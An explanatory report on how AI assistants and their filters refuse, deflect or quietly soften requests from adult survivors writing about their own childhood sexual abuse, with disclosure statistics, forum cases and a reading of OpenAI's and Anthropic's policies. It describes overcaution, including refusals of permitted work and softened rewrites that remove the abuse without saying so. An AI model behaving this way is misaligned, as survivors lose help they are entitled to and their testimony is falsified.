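# AI assistant refusals of child sexual abuse survivors writing about their own childhood

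## What do survivors ask AI assistants to do, and what forms can a refusal take?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write, edit and discuss text when users type requests. Some adults who were sexually abused as children use them to draft a memoir, revise a poem or make sense of a journal about the abuse. The companies that run the assistants forbid sexual content about children, and they enforce the ban through model training, automatic filters and action against accounts. An honest account of childhood sexual abuse describes a sexual crime against a child, so a survivor who asks for help with a chapter can be blocked by measures meant to stop people from producing abuse material.

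"Survivor" here means an adult who was sexually abused as a child; some people prefer "victim", and some want neither word. Testimony is a survivor's own account of the abuse, in any literary form. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is material that depicts the sexual abuse or sexualisation of a child, and countries' laws differ on whether text alone counts. Sexualising a child means presenting the child as an object of sexual interest, which is different from stating that someone abused a child. Non-graphic writing names what the abuser did without describing bodies or sexual acts in detail.

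### Childhood abuse and late disclosure

The UK's Office for National Statistics divides child sexual abuse into non-contact abuse (which includes online experiences), contact abuse, and rape or assault by penetration (including attempts). It counts abuse by other children as well as by adults. On that definition, the Crime Survey for England and Wales for the year ending March 2024 estimated that 9.1% of adults, or 4.3 million people, had experienced sexual abuse before the age of 18. The figure was 13.9% for women and 4.1% for men.

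Worldwide estimates are higher. Cagney, Spencer and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of sexual violence against children and age at first exposure*, estimated that 18.9% of females and 14.8% of males had experienced sexual violence in childhood as of 2023. Their definition is narrower than the British one because it requires unwanted physical contact and excludes online abuse, but they adjusted their data for underreporting in face-to-face interviews. The male estimate is uncertain, with a range of 9.5% to 23.5%, and is based on data from 77 countries, compared with 141 for females.

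Most of these people did not disclose the abuse, meaning tell someone about it, while it was happening. In the ONS figures, 43.1% of victims disclosed at the time (47.0% of women, 29.3% of men). *Disclosure and non-disclosure of childhood sexual abuse in Australia* (Mathews, Finkelhor and colleagues, 2024) used a nationally representative survey and found that 45.2% of people with a history of child sexual abuse had never told anyone before the survey. Only 46.2% of those aged 45 and over had ever disclosed, compared with 70.5% of those aged 16 to 24, although the older group had had decades longer to do so.

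It is harder to say how long the others wait. *Disclosure of child sexual abuse* (2013), a review of earlier research, cites a study of 288 adults in which 47% had waited more than a year and 28% had told nobody before the survey. (The percentages the review gives for that study add up to more than 100%, so the two groups may overlap.) The longest delays appear among people who came forward to Australia's Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse, who had taken 23.9 years on average, according to *Research + Reform*, a page from the Australian child protection charity Bravehearts. They chose to speak to an inquiry about institutions, many of them long after the events, so the average does not apply to survivors in general, but it does show that a gap of decades is not unusual.

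Survivors' reasons for not telling sooner are fairly consistent. Among people in the ONS survey who did not tell at once, 49.1% gave embarrassment, humiliation or shame as a reason, 27.1% thought nobody would believe them, and 25.9% thought it was their fault. The Child Abuse Royal Commission's *Identifying and disclosing child sexual abuse* reports that, of survivors who discussed barriers in private sessions and had first told as adults, 22.6% had expected not to be believed. Children may also not tell because they have no name for what happened. Bravehearts cites a survey of Finnish youth in which half of those who reported sexual experiences with someone at least five years older did not call them abuse.

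A survivor may be 40 or 60 before they first describe the abuse in a full sentence, spoken or written. Some people write about it before they say it aloud. If they do so in a chat window, the assistant's reply is the first response to their disclosure, and a bad first response can itself do harm.

### The writing and the tasks

Survivors who write memoirs present their accounts as true and expect others to read them. The first difficulty is often working out the sequence of events, because childhood memories come back in fragments and out of order, with gaps. A survivor might give an assistant twenty scattered notes and ask for a timeline, then ask for a rough draft from the notes, and a year later ask for a line edit of the finished chapter.

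Creative nonfiction keeps to the facts but uses techniques from fiction, such as scene, dialogue and a controlled point of view. Autobiographical fiction also changes names, places and events. Writers in both forms tend to want feedback on whether the child narrator sounds like a child, whether a scene should stop earlier, and whether a reader will understand what the abuser did if the text names the abuse without describing it. Fiction is harder for an assistant to handle than memoir because the text need not state that the story happened to its author.

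Poems are short and usually finished, or nearly so, when the poet shares them. The poet wants feedback on a line break or an image, or a translation. A poem may also leave unclear who is speaking and at what age. That ambiguity can strengthen the poem, but it makes the text harder for an AI system to classify.

A private journal has no intended reader, and requests for help with one are looser. A survivor may ask an assistant to summarise a month of entries before a therapy appointment, suggest a few questions to write about, or help find a plain word for something. The entries are raw and unedited for tone.

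Survivors can use any of this in a statement, which may be an account for the police, a victim's statement for a court, a submission to an inquiry, or a letter to the family. A statement has stricter requirements than the literary forms. The dates and the order of events have to be right, and the words for the abuse have to stay as the survivor chose them.

Much of this work is transformation, in which the assistant edits, summarises or translates text the survivor supplies, so the survivor has already decided the content. Drafting from notes carries rather different risks because the assistant has to write sentences of its own. Any detail about the abuse that it adds is invented, which falsifies the testimony and moves the output closer to what the companies forbid.

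### How many survivors use chatbots

The most widely reported account comes from Gabrielle Shaw, chief executive of the UK's National Association for People Abused in Childhood (NAPAC), which runs a support line. She told the Guardian that over the previous six to twelve months some callers had said ChatGPT referred them, after they used it for "therapy and exploration". eWEEK's *ChatGPT as a First Step in Reporting Organised and Ritual Abuse* (2026) relayed her account in March but gives no count of the callers who named ChatGPT. Shaw was discussing organised and ritual abuse, which accounted for 1,310 of the charity's 36,700 calls over nine years, or under 4%. The Indian broadcaster NDTV quotes Shaw as having "mixed feelings" about the practice, though she added that "if it's a route into support, that has to be a good thing".

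*Intentional By Design* (Holden, 2026) reported that in a national survey of 645 people, 259 of them survivors of sexual assault, at least one in four were using AI chatbots to help process their experiences. The wording leaves unclear whether that is a quarter of the survivors or of everyone surveyed. The article appeared on the site of Our Wave, a US nonprofit that runs an online community for survivors of sexual harm. The survey appears to be the one behind *Bridging the Gaps* (2026), a needs assessment from the US National Sexual Violence Resource Center (NSVRC). That report gives the same numbers of respondents and survivors but no chatbot figure, so Our Wave is the only source for the figure for now. The survey also covers sexual harm at any age, not only in childhood, and the researchers recruited through online research platforms and social media, which probably favours people who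 already use chatbots.

The NSVRC findings help explain the appeal. Respondents named stigma or shame (52%), fear of disclosure (51%) and cost (46%) as major barriers to getting help, and they ranked anonymity and round-the-clock availability highest among the features they wanted in digital resources. A chatbot offers the availability and at least a feeling of anonymity, at little or no cost. The Nation (2025) similarly described sexual-assault survivors turning to ChatGPT to fill a gap left by unequal access to mental-health care. Survivors may also be turning to chatbots at a younger age than before. In a US survey of more than 1,000 children aged 9 to 17, Thorn (2026), a child-protection nonprofit, found that those who had experienced an online sexual interaction were twice as likely to seek help from a chatbot as those who had experienced online bullying.

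None of the evidence above is about writing itself. The closest comes from *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts about mental health. Users described ChatGPT turning their unorganised thoughts into clear language, drafting messages for difficult conversations and helping them prepare for therapy sessions. These uses roughly match the journal and statement tasks above, but the posters were people discussing mental health in general, not survivors in particular.

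Academic research has barely addressed this question. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Prevention of Intimate Partner Violence* (Marcantonio, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 studies of chatbots and partner or sexual violence. Twenty-six described chatbots built for specific purposes, such as documenting or reporting incidents. General assistants appeared to answer questions about violence accurately. That is encouraging, but answering a question about assault is a different task from editing a survivor's account of their own. The review also excluded studies that dealt only with childhood sexual abuse, so it cannot settle how much research on that group exists. Many survivors seem to use chatbots, but nobody in this literature appears to have counted how many use them to write.

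### Where a request can stop

A request can fail at three points, and the survivor usually cannot see which one it was.

The most familiar refusals come from the assistant's own training. Developers reward some replies and penalise others, often following a written set of rules, until the model declines certain kinds of request. The refusal appears as ordinary prose in the chat. Whether the model refuses depends on the whole conversation and is not perfectly consistent, so two survivors with similar chapters may get different answers.

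A classifier is a separate model that scores text for a forbidden category. The company can run one on the user's message before the assistant replies, or on the reply as it appears. If the score passes a threshold, the software blocks the text or flags the account. The assistant may have written a good edit that the survivor never sees. The notice on the screen tends to be generic because the score comes without reasons.

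A classifier can only score the categories its makers gave it. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) predicts that when disclosure is not one of those categories, the chat model will improvise in ways nobody measures. Its test ran six chat models through five invented conversations in which a child reveals abuse, violence or distress. When the child reported abuse of a named friend and asked how to keep it secret, all six models identified the harm and refused. When the child mentioned their own situation in passing and asked for nothing, none responded that way. The test was small and concerned children, not adults writing about their childhood. Still, the result suggests that refusal depends heavily on how a person discloses abuse and what they ask for, and that these systems have no consistent way of handling such accounts.

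The company can also act on flags by warning the survivor or by restricting or banning the account, sometimes after staff review. A ban is more serious than a single refused reply because it can remove access to the whole service and to saved conversations, which may include the manuscript if the survivor drafts in the chat window.

Many journaling and writing apps run on another company's model, which can block survivors' requests even if the app's makers never chose this. This happened in 2025 with apps built on Google's Gemini.

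### What the survivor sees

A refusal here means that an assistant declines to do what the user asked or a filter blocks the reply. A deflection avoids the task without openly declining it. Survivors can encounter six forms of these responses.

| Form | What appears on the screen | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | A statement that the assistant cannot help with this text | Training, or a classifier on the user's message |
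| Hotline redirection | Sympathy and a helpline number, with no edit | Training |
| Softened rewrite | An edited passage from which the abuse has gone | Training |
| Vanishing reply | Text that starts to appear, then a notice in its place | A classifier on the reply |
| Ended conversation | A closed chat that takes no further messages | Training or a classifier, depending on the product |
| Warning or ban | A notice of a rule violation, or a locked account | Action against the account |

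A hotline referral is hard to judge because it is sometimes the right response. NAPAC's callers reached a person because ChatGPT referred them. But the same referral is a deflection when the survivor is in no danger, has had a therapist for ten years and asked only for a tighter second paragraph. If the assistant gives the number and also makes the edit, it hasn't refused.

A softened rewrite does harm that is harder to notice. Suppose a survivor submits the sentence "My stepfather sexually abused me from the age of eight" and the assistant returns "My relationship with my stepfather was difficult from an early age." The new sentence is grammatical and kind in tone, but it no longer mentions the abuse. In a memoir, this is a bad edit that the author will probably catch. In a long police statement, which a tired person may check only once, it could alter the evidence.

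A reply that disappears or an account warning implies that the survivor has done something wrong, which a plain refusal need not do. The survivor sees a helpful reply replaced by a notice about prohibited content, or opens an email that classes their writing about their own childhood under child exploitation. They can't tell from a generic notice whether a person has read the text or only a program has scored it.

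Some of these stops are correct under the developer's rules, for example where a draft goes well beyond non-graphic description. Over-refusal covers only cases where the assistant or the filter stops a request that those rules permit. Public complaints probably undercount softened rewrites, because a survivor whose paragraph comes back vaguer may conclude that the assistant writes badly, whereas a ban or a flat refusal gives them something to screenshot.

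## What refusals have survivors and developers reported?

Public first-hand reports are few, and none found so far comes from an adult who says an assistant refused to edit a memoir, essay or poem about childhood sexual abuse. Most of the detail comes from three sources. In *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, a post on Google's developer forum, the maker of an app for rape and trauma survivors complains that a new Gemini model stopped working with survivors' accounts of their experiences. *Clarifying Content Policy on Discussing Personal Experiences*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, opens with a post by a ChatGPT user who kept a journal about childhood and received warnings. In a guest post for the CPTSD Foundation, an organisation for people with complex post-traumatic stress disorder, a survivor who works as a ghostwriter describes trying ChatGPT.

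| | Survivors' app | Childhood journal | Ghostwriter's trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The app's developer | A user in therapy | A survivor who writes for a living |
| Interest | Contract talks with Google | Fear of losing the account | An article about what AI can't do |
| Task | Turn survivors' accounts into formal reports | Explore feelings about childhood | Find synonyms, answer questions about trauma |
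| System and date | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, May 2025 | ChatGPT, May 2024 or earlier | ChatGPT, April 2023 |
| Reported result | Refusals and boilerplate | Repeated flags, two warning emails | An answer to every question |
| Published record | None, though the developer offered redacted examples | None from the user | Several prompts and parts of the replies |

Only the ghostwriter shows the prompts they typed, and ChatGPT did not refuse any of their requests. The two people who report refusals or warnings did not publish conversations that others could check.

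### Gemini and the survivors' app, May 2025

Google sells access to its Gemini models through an API, which lets another company's software send text to a model and get a reply. Developers can adjust how strictly Google filters categories such as explicit material and hate speech, because an app for health care or journalism may have to handle text that a homework helper doesn't.

Jack Darcy, a software developer and security researcher in Brisbane, built three apps on Gemini called VOXHELIX, AUDIOHELIX and VIDEOHELIX. One of them turned unfiltered accounts of incidents into audio and formal documents, according to Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support*, which retells Darcy's interview with The Register. The forum post describes what is evidently the same project, so Darcy almost certainly wrote it. Users described what had happened in their own words, and the app turned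 their account into a structured report to take to the police, a lawyer or a therapist. Some survivors of childhood abuse need similar help with statements. But the app served survivors of sexual violence in general, and the post gives no figure for how many were writing about childhood.

The app had its own filtering layer, which users could switch off. Darcy says this worked until Google released a new version of the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06, on 6 May. *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering* claims that from then on the model shut down, declined to engage or produced boilerplate "worse than nothing", even with every filter disabled. Darcy also told The Register that the new version refused to give general mental-health support that the old one had given. Users reported getting stuck partway through intake interviews with clients.

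Techzine suggests that the update had made the filter settings unusable, which would explain refusals with the filters off. The settings may also have worked without affecting the refusals, since they control the filters around the model and not what the model learned to decline in training. The replies Darcy describes fit this second explanation better, because they were written refusals and boilerplate, not blocking notices. Google never said which explanation was correct.

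(The two accounts also appear to disagree about the settings. Techzine writes that the model refused with the security settings "fully enabled", where the forum post says disabled. The post is the first-hand source, and Darcy's complaint makes little sense if he had left the filters on, so the article probably means that he had enabled every permission.)

The app probably changed, even though Darcy had changed nothing, because of how Google handled the version names. Many developers had built on the March version, whose name ended in 03-25. When the May version came out, Google redirected requests for the March name to the new model. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a long complaint thread on the same forum, one developer posted the data attached to a reply, which showed that the app had requested the March model and that the response was labeled 05-06. *What is the status of Gemini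 Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) quotes the release announcement, in which Google told developers that the old name now pointed to the new model and that they needed to do nothing. Developers had notice on the day but no time to test, so posters overstated slightly when they called the switch silent.

Darcy's evidence has limits. He was negotiating a contract with Google worth five figures a month and had met its staff several times, so he had a commercial reason to press the company in public. But a developer about to sign such a contract also has little to gain from inventing a fault. He offered redacted examples but posted none. Only his own statement supports the claim that therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies used the apps.

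The apparent corroboration is also weaker than it looks. Techzine mentions a second app, InnerPiece, for people with post-traumatic stress disorder or a history of abuse, whose users were told that their experiences were too explicit to process. But this information came through Darcy, which makes it less valuable than a report from InnerPiece's developer. A post in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* says that the update was turning rape victims away, but Darcy may well have written that post too. Later in the thread, another developer offers help to a user called "wowitsjack" whose app had broken.

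Some of the failures may have been unrelated to the subject. Other developers in the thread, with different apps, reported that the new model used up its output allowance on internal reasoning and then returned an error. This fault could stop a long incident report halfway, and a survivor would find it hard to tell from a refusal. It can't explain a written refusal, though, so Darcy's users may have run into two separate problems.

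Several people replied to the complaints, with some justification, that Google had labelled the model a preview, meant for testing and not for finished products. The developer who started the main thread conceded that Google's documentation allowed it to change or remove preview models without notice. He had chosen a model with no promise of stability for a tool that prepared statements for the police. His users, who were in the middle of their accounts when it failed, presumably didn't know the model could change.

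Google confirmed to the press that it knew of the report but gave no explanation. Judging by the amended title of the forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, Google took eight days to respond there. The response thanked developers and promised to consider their comments on dated versions, but did not mention survivors or refusals. Darcy had instead asked for the return of settings that let consenting users work with sensitive material.

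In the meantime, developers looked for the old model themselves. *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* reports a test that sent the same requests to both versions on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses, with randomness set to the minimum. The outputs differed, which indicated that the March model was still running there under its own name. The developer who ran the test recommended Vertex AI to "wowitsjack" as a stopgap. Darcy could have restored the earlier behaviour, at least for a while, by moving his apps there.

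Google soon replaced the May version too. *Gemini 2.5 Pro From 0506 to 0605* quotes Google's notice that support would end on 19 June 2025, and according to a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, requests for that version now go to the general release. Outside testers can therefore no longer send a survivor's account to the model that Darcy says refused it. His report is plausible and unusually exact about the date and version, but the evidence for it will probably never get much stronger.

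### Warnings over a journal

The OpenAI thread comes closer to a survivor's private writing. The user who opened it had adapted a journaling exercise from therapy and was using ChatGPT to work through the emotional side of childhood experiences, which they found "incredibly useful" alongside continuing treatment. They said that they avoided explicit detail but that OpenAI repeatedly flagged their messages and then sent an email threatening suspension. The email invited them to reply if they thought OpenAI had made a mistake and promised an answer within a week. Nine days later, they had received a second warning but no answer.

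The second warning seems to have been unrelated to the journal. The user had been discussing *Crime and Punishment* with ChatGPT and guessed that a remark about getting away with murder had triggered it. OpenAI did not confirm this. The emails explained so little that the user could not tell whether writing about childhood or discussing Dostoevsky had put the account at risk.

In this report, the user never says that the childhood experiences included sexual abuse. They could not reproduce the messages, and at one point they wrote that they weren't very confused about why OpenAI had flagged them. They also admitted that they had tried early on to get around the warnings. Some of the flags may have been correct under the rules, and some may have been a response to the workarounds rather than the journal. The thread is fairly good evidence that the user found the tool useful, then received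 unexplained warnings, got no answer to an appeal and was left frightened. Another participant thought the silence was inevitable because OpenAI then had roughly 800 employees and billions of visits to its site.

Further down, *Clarifying Content Policy on Discussing Personal Experiences* contains the only automated record of a flag in any of these reports. A participant took a passage that someone else had quoted and ran it through OpenAI's moderation tool for developers. The tool marked it as sexual and as sexual content involving minors, but not as harassment, hate or self-harm. The output cannot show whether the passage was testimony or whether a person would have agreed with the label. The participant added that ChatGPT at the time put an orange notice on text with a medium score and removed text with a high one. That would explain the replies that vanish from the screen.

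A few other posts on the same forum involve related material, though none is a survivor's own story:

- In foreverlaur, in *Usage Policy Content Violation*, a paying user, reports months of flags on psychiatric intake notes, with no change after repeated feedback.
- *Flagged to be in violation of policies* concerns an article about abuse at boarding schools for Native American children, which the US Department of the Interior had itself documented. The poster's own history is unknown.
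- The author of *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)* lost a ChatGPT account and suspected a chat-moderation bot they had built, whose instructions described the content it should delete. The suspension email referred to an earlier warning that they could not find.

The boarding-school article is the most relevant to memoir because it is a factual account of crimes against children, backed by a public source. If the banned developer's suspicion is right, a system mistook instructions for removing abusive messages for an attempt to produce them. But ban reports are the hardest to assess. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says that the company bans accounts that seek abusive stories about minors. Someone banned for that could write the same puzzled post as someone banned by mistake, and an outsider could not tell from the posts which ban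 was the mistake.

### Reports of help

The ghostwriter's post for the CPTSD Foundation is the only detailed account here by someone who identifies as having been sexually abused as a child. They wanted to know whether AI could write a personal story that sounded true. They disliked the words "survivor" and "victim", so they asked ChatGPT for ten synonyms for each, and rejected all twenty. The ghostwriter, who is also a mountain climber, preferred "innocent child" or "mountain climber". They then asked how silence about child sexual abuse shows up in physical symptoms. In about a minute, ChatGPT wrote a short essay that they judged accurate but incomplete.

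The ghostwriter last asked ChatGPT to describe a dissociative episode, in which a person loses their normal connection with their memory or surroundings. The ghostwriter had lived through such episodes for about a year and a half, as memories of the abuse came back, and had been trying to describe them. ChatGPT produced seven paragraphs on experiences such as emotional numbness, floating and lost time. The result read like "a clinician trying to sound clinical", and the ghostwriter went back to working on the passage alone.

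In 2023, ChatGPT evidently answered requests about child sexual abuse, but they were all for general information or a list of words. The ghostwriter did not test the request most likely to be refused, which is to paste in an account of the abuse and ask for an edit. Their complaint also suggests that an assistant can accept the task and still give a writer nothing they can use, which a count of refusals would miss.

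The other evidence of help comes mostly from the complaints themselves. The journaling user was defending a tool they valued, and Darcy's anger makes sense only if Gemini had been handling survivors' accounts well until May 2025. Another participant in *Clarifying Content Policy on Discussing Personal Experiences* said people had privately reported being able to tell an AI things they could not tell a person, and finding the replies therapeutic. This account is second-hand and not specifically about abuse. The NAPAC callers whom ChatGPT referred to the support line are better evidence because the charity's staff spoke to them, though a referral is not help with writing.

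### How far such reports can go

Darcy wrote in his post that the tool built to give victims a voice was silencing them again. A broader argument applies to AI assistants in general. Many abused children learn that talking about the abuse is dangerous. When one of them, as an adult, finally describes it to an assistant, the assistant may respond with a hotline number, then close the chat if they describe it again. According to this argument, the assistant is treating a description of abuse as abuse itself, and repeating the abuser's rule that the victim must not talk about it.

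This is a persuasive account of what a refusal could mean to someone, but it can't serve as a report of a refusal because it describes a typical conversation, with no date, model or wording to check. Even if all its claims about silence are correct, they don't show how often assistants close such chats.

These reports can't show how often assistants refuse, because they come from people who chose to post, and nobody knows how many others sent similar text and got a good edit. Support forums over-represent failures, since a user whose journal entry came back tidied up has no reason to post there. Charities hear about too few failures, because people whom an assistant discouraged from seeking help don't call them. Counts from either source are therefore a poor measure of the refusal rate, and estimating it requires tests with fixed prompts.

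There are also good reasons to think that survivors' own reports are missing. Developer forums attract people who build software, which is partly why a developer wrote the fullest complaint. A survivor who has told nobody about the abuse is also unlikely to dispute in public how a technology company classified their writing about it. A convincing log of a refused chapter includes the chapter itself, so to prove the refusal, the survivor would have to publish the testimony, perhaps before their family had read it.

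For these reasons, the lack of a well-documented memoir case is weak evidence that such refusals are rare, and it doesn't justify assuming that they are common. The reports collected here show only that people working with accounts of sexual violence or with childhood memories have reported both useful help and abrupt stops, sometimes from the same product, and that the companies explained little when users asked why.

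The reports about survivors' accounts, childhood journaling and the ghostwriter's trial may also be outdated, because they date from 2023 to 2025 and the companies have replaced their models several times since. A survivor using an assistant in late 2026 might get a better or worse reply than Darcy's users did. A dated, redacted prompt and reply from a current model would be better evidence of how assistants respond now than any of the posts above.

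## What do the companies' rules say about a survivor's own story?

Whether blocking a memoir chapter counts as over-refusal depends on the developer's own rules. The two published documents most directly relevant to survivors are the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which lists what people may not do with Claude and the company's other products.

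Neither document is a reliable guide to what an assistant will do. OpenAI says in the Model Spec that its production models do not yet fully reflect the text, and that the public version may leave out some details. But a survivor can use the documents to check whether a refusal was consistent with the company's published rules.

### OpenAI's ban and its exception

OpenAI's Model Spec divides the content it limits into three groups. Restricted content includes instructions for making weapons and private personal data, and the assistant may sometimes work on it if the user supplied it. Sensitive content includes erotica, gore and depictions of non-consensual sex. The assistant may produce it in a suitable context, such as art, news or history, or when transforming the user's own text. The third group, prohibited content, contains only sexual content involving minors. The assistant may never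 produce it, even by transforming something the user wrote. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarised the February 2025 version in the same terms, so this is not a recent tightening.

What an assistant may do with a manuscript therefore depends on the survivor's age at the time of the abuse. Suppose two memoirists ask for a line edit of equally explicit accounts of being raped. If the first was 25 at the time, the passage is sensitive content, and the assistant can edit it because the user supplied it and memoir is an artistic context. If the second was nine, the assistant can't return an edited version, however good the reason. It can't translate the passage either, because OpenAI treats disallowed content the same way in any language.

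OpenAI gives this ban its highest level of authority, "root", which neither developers nor users can override. A developer such as Darcy therefore couldn't get a setting from OpenAI that relaxes the ban for consenting survivors. A survivor's explanation can't override the ban either, but it can show the assistant that the exception applies.

OpenAI's exception lets the assistant discuss the subject in non-graphic educational contexts, in a factual tone. These contexts include "non-graphic depictions within personal harm anecdotes", such as references to rape or abuse. OpenAI probably meant to protect personal accounts in their own right, since people rarely tell anecdotes about their own rape as sex education. Taken literally, though, the wording treats a personal anecdote as a kind of educational context, which would exclude a private journal that doesn't teach anyone.

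Under the ban, the assistant must not "introduce, elaborate on, endorse, justify" sexual content involving minors, or offer other ways to get it. Correcting the tenses in a restrained chapter does none of these things. Filling a gap in the survivor's memory with an invented account of the abuse would introduce such content, and making the abuse itself more vivid would elaborate on it.

OpenAI illustrates the rule with one example, in which a user asks for a story about a high-school freshman having sex with a maths teacher. In the approved reply, the assistant declines and offers a related story "without sexual detail" about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences. In the reply marked as a violation, the assistant starts writing the requested story. A teacher's abuse of a student is therefore a permitted subject, even in fiction, as long as the assistant leaves out the sexual content.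 Offering an alternative also fits "safe completion", the approach that replaced OpenAI's earlier refusal style in September 2025, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. Under this approach, the assistant is meant to be more helpful and open about where the limits are.

The example doesn't help survivors much, because the user presents abuse as sex and gives no sign of describing their own life. It also shows only the mistake of writing a forbidden story. Elsewhere in the Model Spec, OpenAI marks needless refusals as violations, including refusals to answer a medical question about sex and to criticise conversion therapy. Under the rule on minors, no example shows an assistant wrongly turning away someone who describes their own abuse. OpenAI presumably includes examples because they affect how models apply the rules, but here it mentions the permitted anecdote only in a subordinate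 phrase.

OpenAI has updated the Model Spec at least twice since October 2025, but the ban and its exception most likely still stand. In December 2025 it announced principles for users under 18. On 18 August 2026 it announced further guidance on teenagers, a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and changes to how assistants handle false premises. Neither announcement mentions the ban or its exception, and OpenAI would probably have announced a significant change to its strictest content rule. Both announcements do mention minor edits, though, and changing one word could matter in a clause this short.

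### Anthropic's policy has no exception for survivors

Anthropic forbids people to use its products to create CSAM or other sexually exploitative content involving minors, to help anyone groom or abuse a child, or to fetishise or sexualise minors, including in fiction and roleplay. It counts anyone under 18 as a minor, whatever the local law. (These details come from the policy as it stood in late November 2026.)

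None of these bans covers a sentence such as "My stepfather sexually abused me", which reports a crime without sexualising the child. Anthropic's ban on depicting incest is harder to reconcile with testimony. It appears under a heading about sexually explicit content, as a separate item from the ban on depicting sex acts. Read literally, it would cover almost any account of abuse by a parent, however restrained. The heading suggests that the ban applies only to explicit text, which is the more sensible reading, since otherwise a user could not even name the crime. Anthropic words its rule on sexual violence in general differently, forbidding users to promote, trivialise or glorify it, and an honest account of abuse does none of those things.

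Anthropic's policy contains no exception for survivors, testimony or memoir. Other rules do have exceptions, which permit security research on systems the user owns, clearly disclosed parody and fiction under the rule on impersonation, and journalism under the rule on surveillance. The omission may be deliberate, or Anthropic may have seen no need to exempt survivors from a ban on sexualising children, because survivors who write about their abuse aren't sexualising children.

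For comparison, Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* policy, which covers social-media posts about the exploitation of adults, explicitly lets survivors share their experiences on Meta's platforms. Meta still removes content that depicts sexual violence. The policy doesn't cover childhood memoirs or the replies of Meta's AI assistant.

In its introduction, Anthropic warns that its real-time safeguards may block some outputs, but adds that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation". This may reassure a survivor whose text has triggered a filter, because it means a generic notice on the screen is not a finding that they did anything wrong. Anthropic also invites people in some fields to apply for adjusted safeguards. It names programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but none for therapists, publishers or people who help survivors prepare statements.

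Anthropic separately forbids intentional attempts to bypass its safeguards, so a survivor who responds to a mistaken block with repeated workarounds could violate the policy even though the original text was acceptable. The ChatGPT user with the childhood journal may have run into a similar problem.

Anthropic also promises to report to the authorities both CSAM and scenarios in which a minor may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse. An account of events 30 years ago would not normally describe such a risk, but it might if the survivor adds that the abuser now looks after his grandchildren. The policy does not explain how Anthropic would treat that sentence in a memoir.

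### Five requests

The table shows how both documents apply to five requests a survivor might make, if neither the survivor's text nor the reply is graphic. In all five cases, OpenAI's rule clearly bars the assistant from returning an edited version of a graphic passage, and Anthropic's ban on depicting sex acts almost certainly does too.

| Request | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's *Usage Policy* |
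|---|---|---|
| Reflect on a journal entry | Clearly allowed | Allowed, because no ban applies |
| Edit a memoir chapter | Allowed on the most natural reading | Allowed if "incest" is read under its heading |
| Work on a poem in the child's voice | Feedback probably allowed, new lines undecided | Undecided |
| Work on a scene from an autobiographical novel | Undecided, but the worked example favours it | Undecided |
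| Edit a police statement | Clearly allowed | Probably allowed, perhaps with extra duties |

**The journal reflection** is the easiest case. A survivor who writes that an uncle abused them and asks why they still feel guilty is clearly telling a personal harm anecdote. The assistant can answer factually without adding anything about the abuse.

Some journal entries will be graphic. OpenAI's ban applies to what the assistant produces, so the Model Spec seems to permit a plain summary for a therapist or a reply about guilt, since neither contains sexual content even if the entry does. Anthropic's policy is addressed to the user and covers depicting sex acts as well as requesting them, so a survivor who pastes in a graphic entry might arguably breach it before Claude replies. Anthropic probably didn't write the rule with that person in mind, but the wording doesn't exclude them.

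Whether OpenAI's rule allows the memoir chapter depends on the meaning of "anecdote". OpenAI more likely chose the word to mark the account as personal than to limit its length. An anecdote is usually a short, informal story about something that really happened, and a chapter of 6,000 words is neither short nor informal. But length has no obvious bearing on whether an account sexualises a child, and a rule that protected two paragraphs and banned twenty would be hard to justify.

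A harder case is a chapter in which 11 paragraphs are restrained and the twelfth is graphic. The rule on minors doesn't cover how to handle the other 11, but a general instruction in the Model Spec applies. When the assistant can't carry out part of a request, OpenAI wants it to say so explicitly and then try to do the rest. It should therefore edit the 11 paragraphs and say that it has left the twelfth unedited. Refusing the whole chapter or softening the text without saying so would not follow this instruction.

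**The poem in the child's voice** raises the question of what counts as a factual tone, which the Model Spec doesn't define. One possible standard comes from INHOPE, an international network of hotlines for reporting CSAM. Its *Sexual vs Factual descriptions* (2023) recommends describing cases with "rape" rather than "non-consensual sex", "abuse" rather than "affair", and "sexual abuse" rather than "sexual relationship". Factual wording in this sense avoids making a crime sound consensual. A poem full of metaphor could easily meet that standard.

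A poem in a child's voice is harder to handle, because a seven-year-old may not know the word "abuse" and may repeat the abuser's name for it. Replacing the child's words with INHOPE's terms would defeat the point of the poem. The assistant might also mistake the child's trust in the abuser for an endorsement of the abuse. But the instruction about tone applies to the assistant, not the poet, so the assistant can comment factually on a line break and leave the child's words as they are. If the poet asks for a new stanza, the assistant has to write as the child, and OpenAI's text doesn't make clear whether that counts as keeping a factual tone.

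Anthropic's policy mentions writing as a minor only in its rules on grooming, where it forbids content designed to impersonate a child. A poem in a child's voice by a named adult deceives nobody, so that ban shouldn't apply. But the policy doesn't expressly permit such a poem, and the assistant still has to judge whether the text sexualises the speaker.

**The novel scene** is undecided for a different reason. OpenAI bans sexual content about minors "whether fictional or real", so basing a graphic scene on real events doesn't make it acceptable. The exception covers personal harm anecdotes, and a novel with changed names and an invented town doesn't look like a personal anecdote unless the author explains where it came from. Even then, the author may have changed so much that the scene no longer records what happened to them.

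The best argument for allowing a survivor's story is OpenAI's worked example, which suggests a fictional narrative about a teacher and a student, without sexual detail. A scene that makes the abuse clear and then cuts to the next morning seems to fit that example, and it would be odd for OpenAI to let a stranger write it but not someone who had lived through the abuse. Anthropic's ban on sexualising minors "in fictional settings" also leaves room for a scene that doesn't sexualise anyone. But under both companies' rules the result depends on how the scene is read, and two careful readers could disagree about a paragraph that names the act and stays with the child's thoughts.

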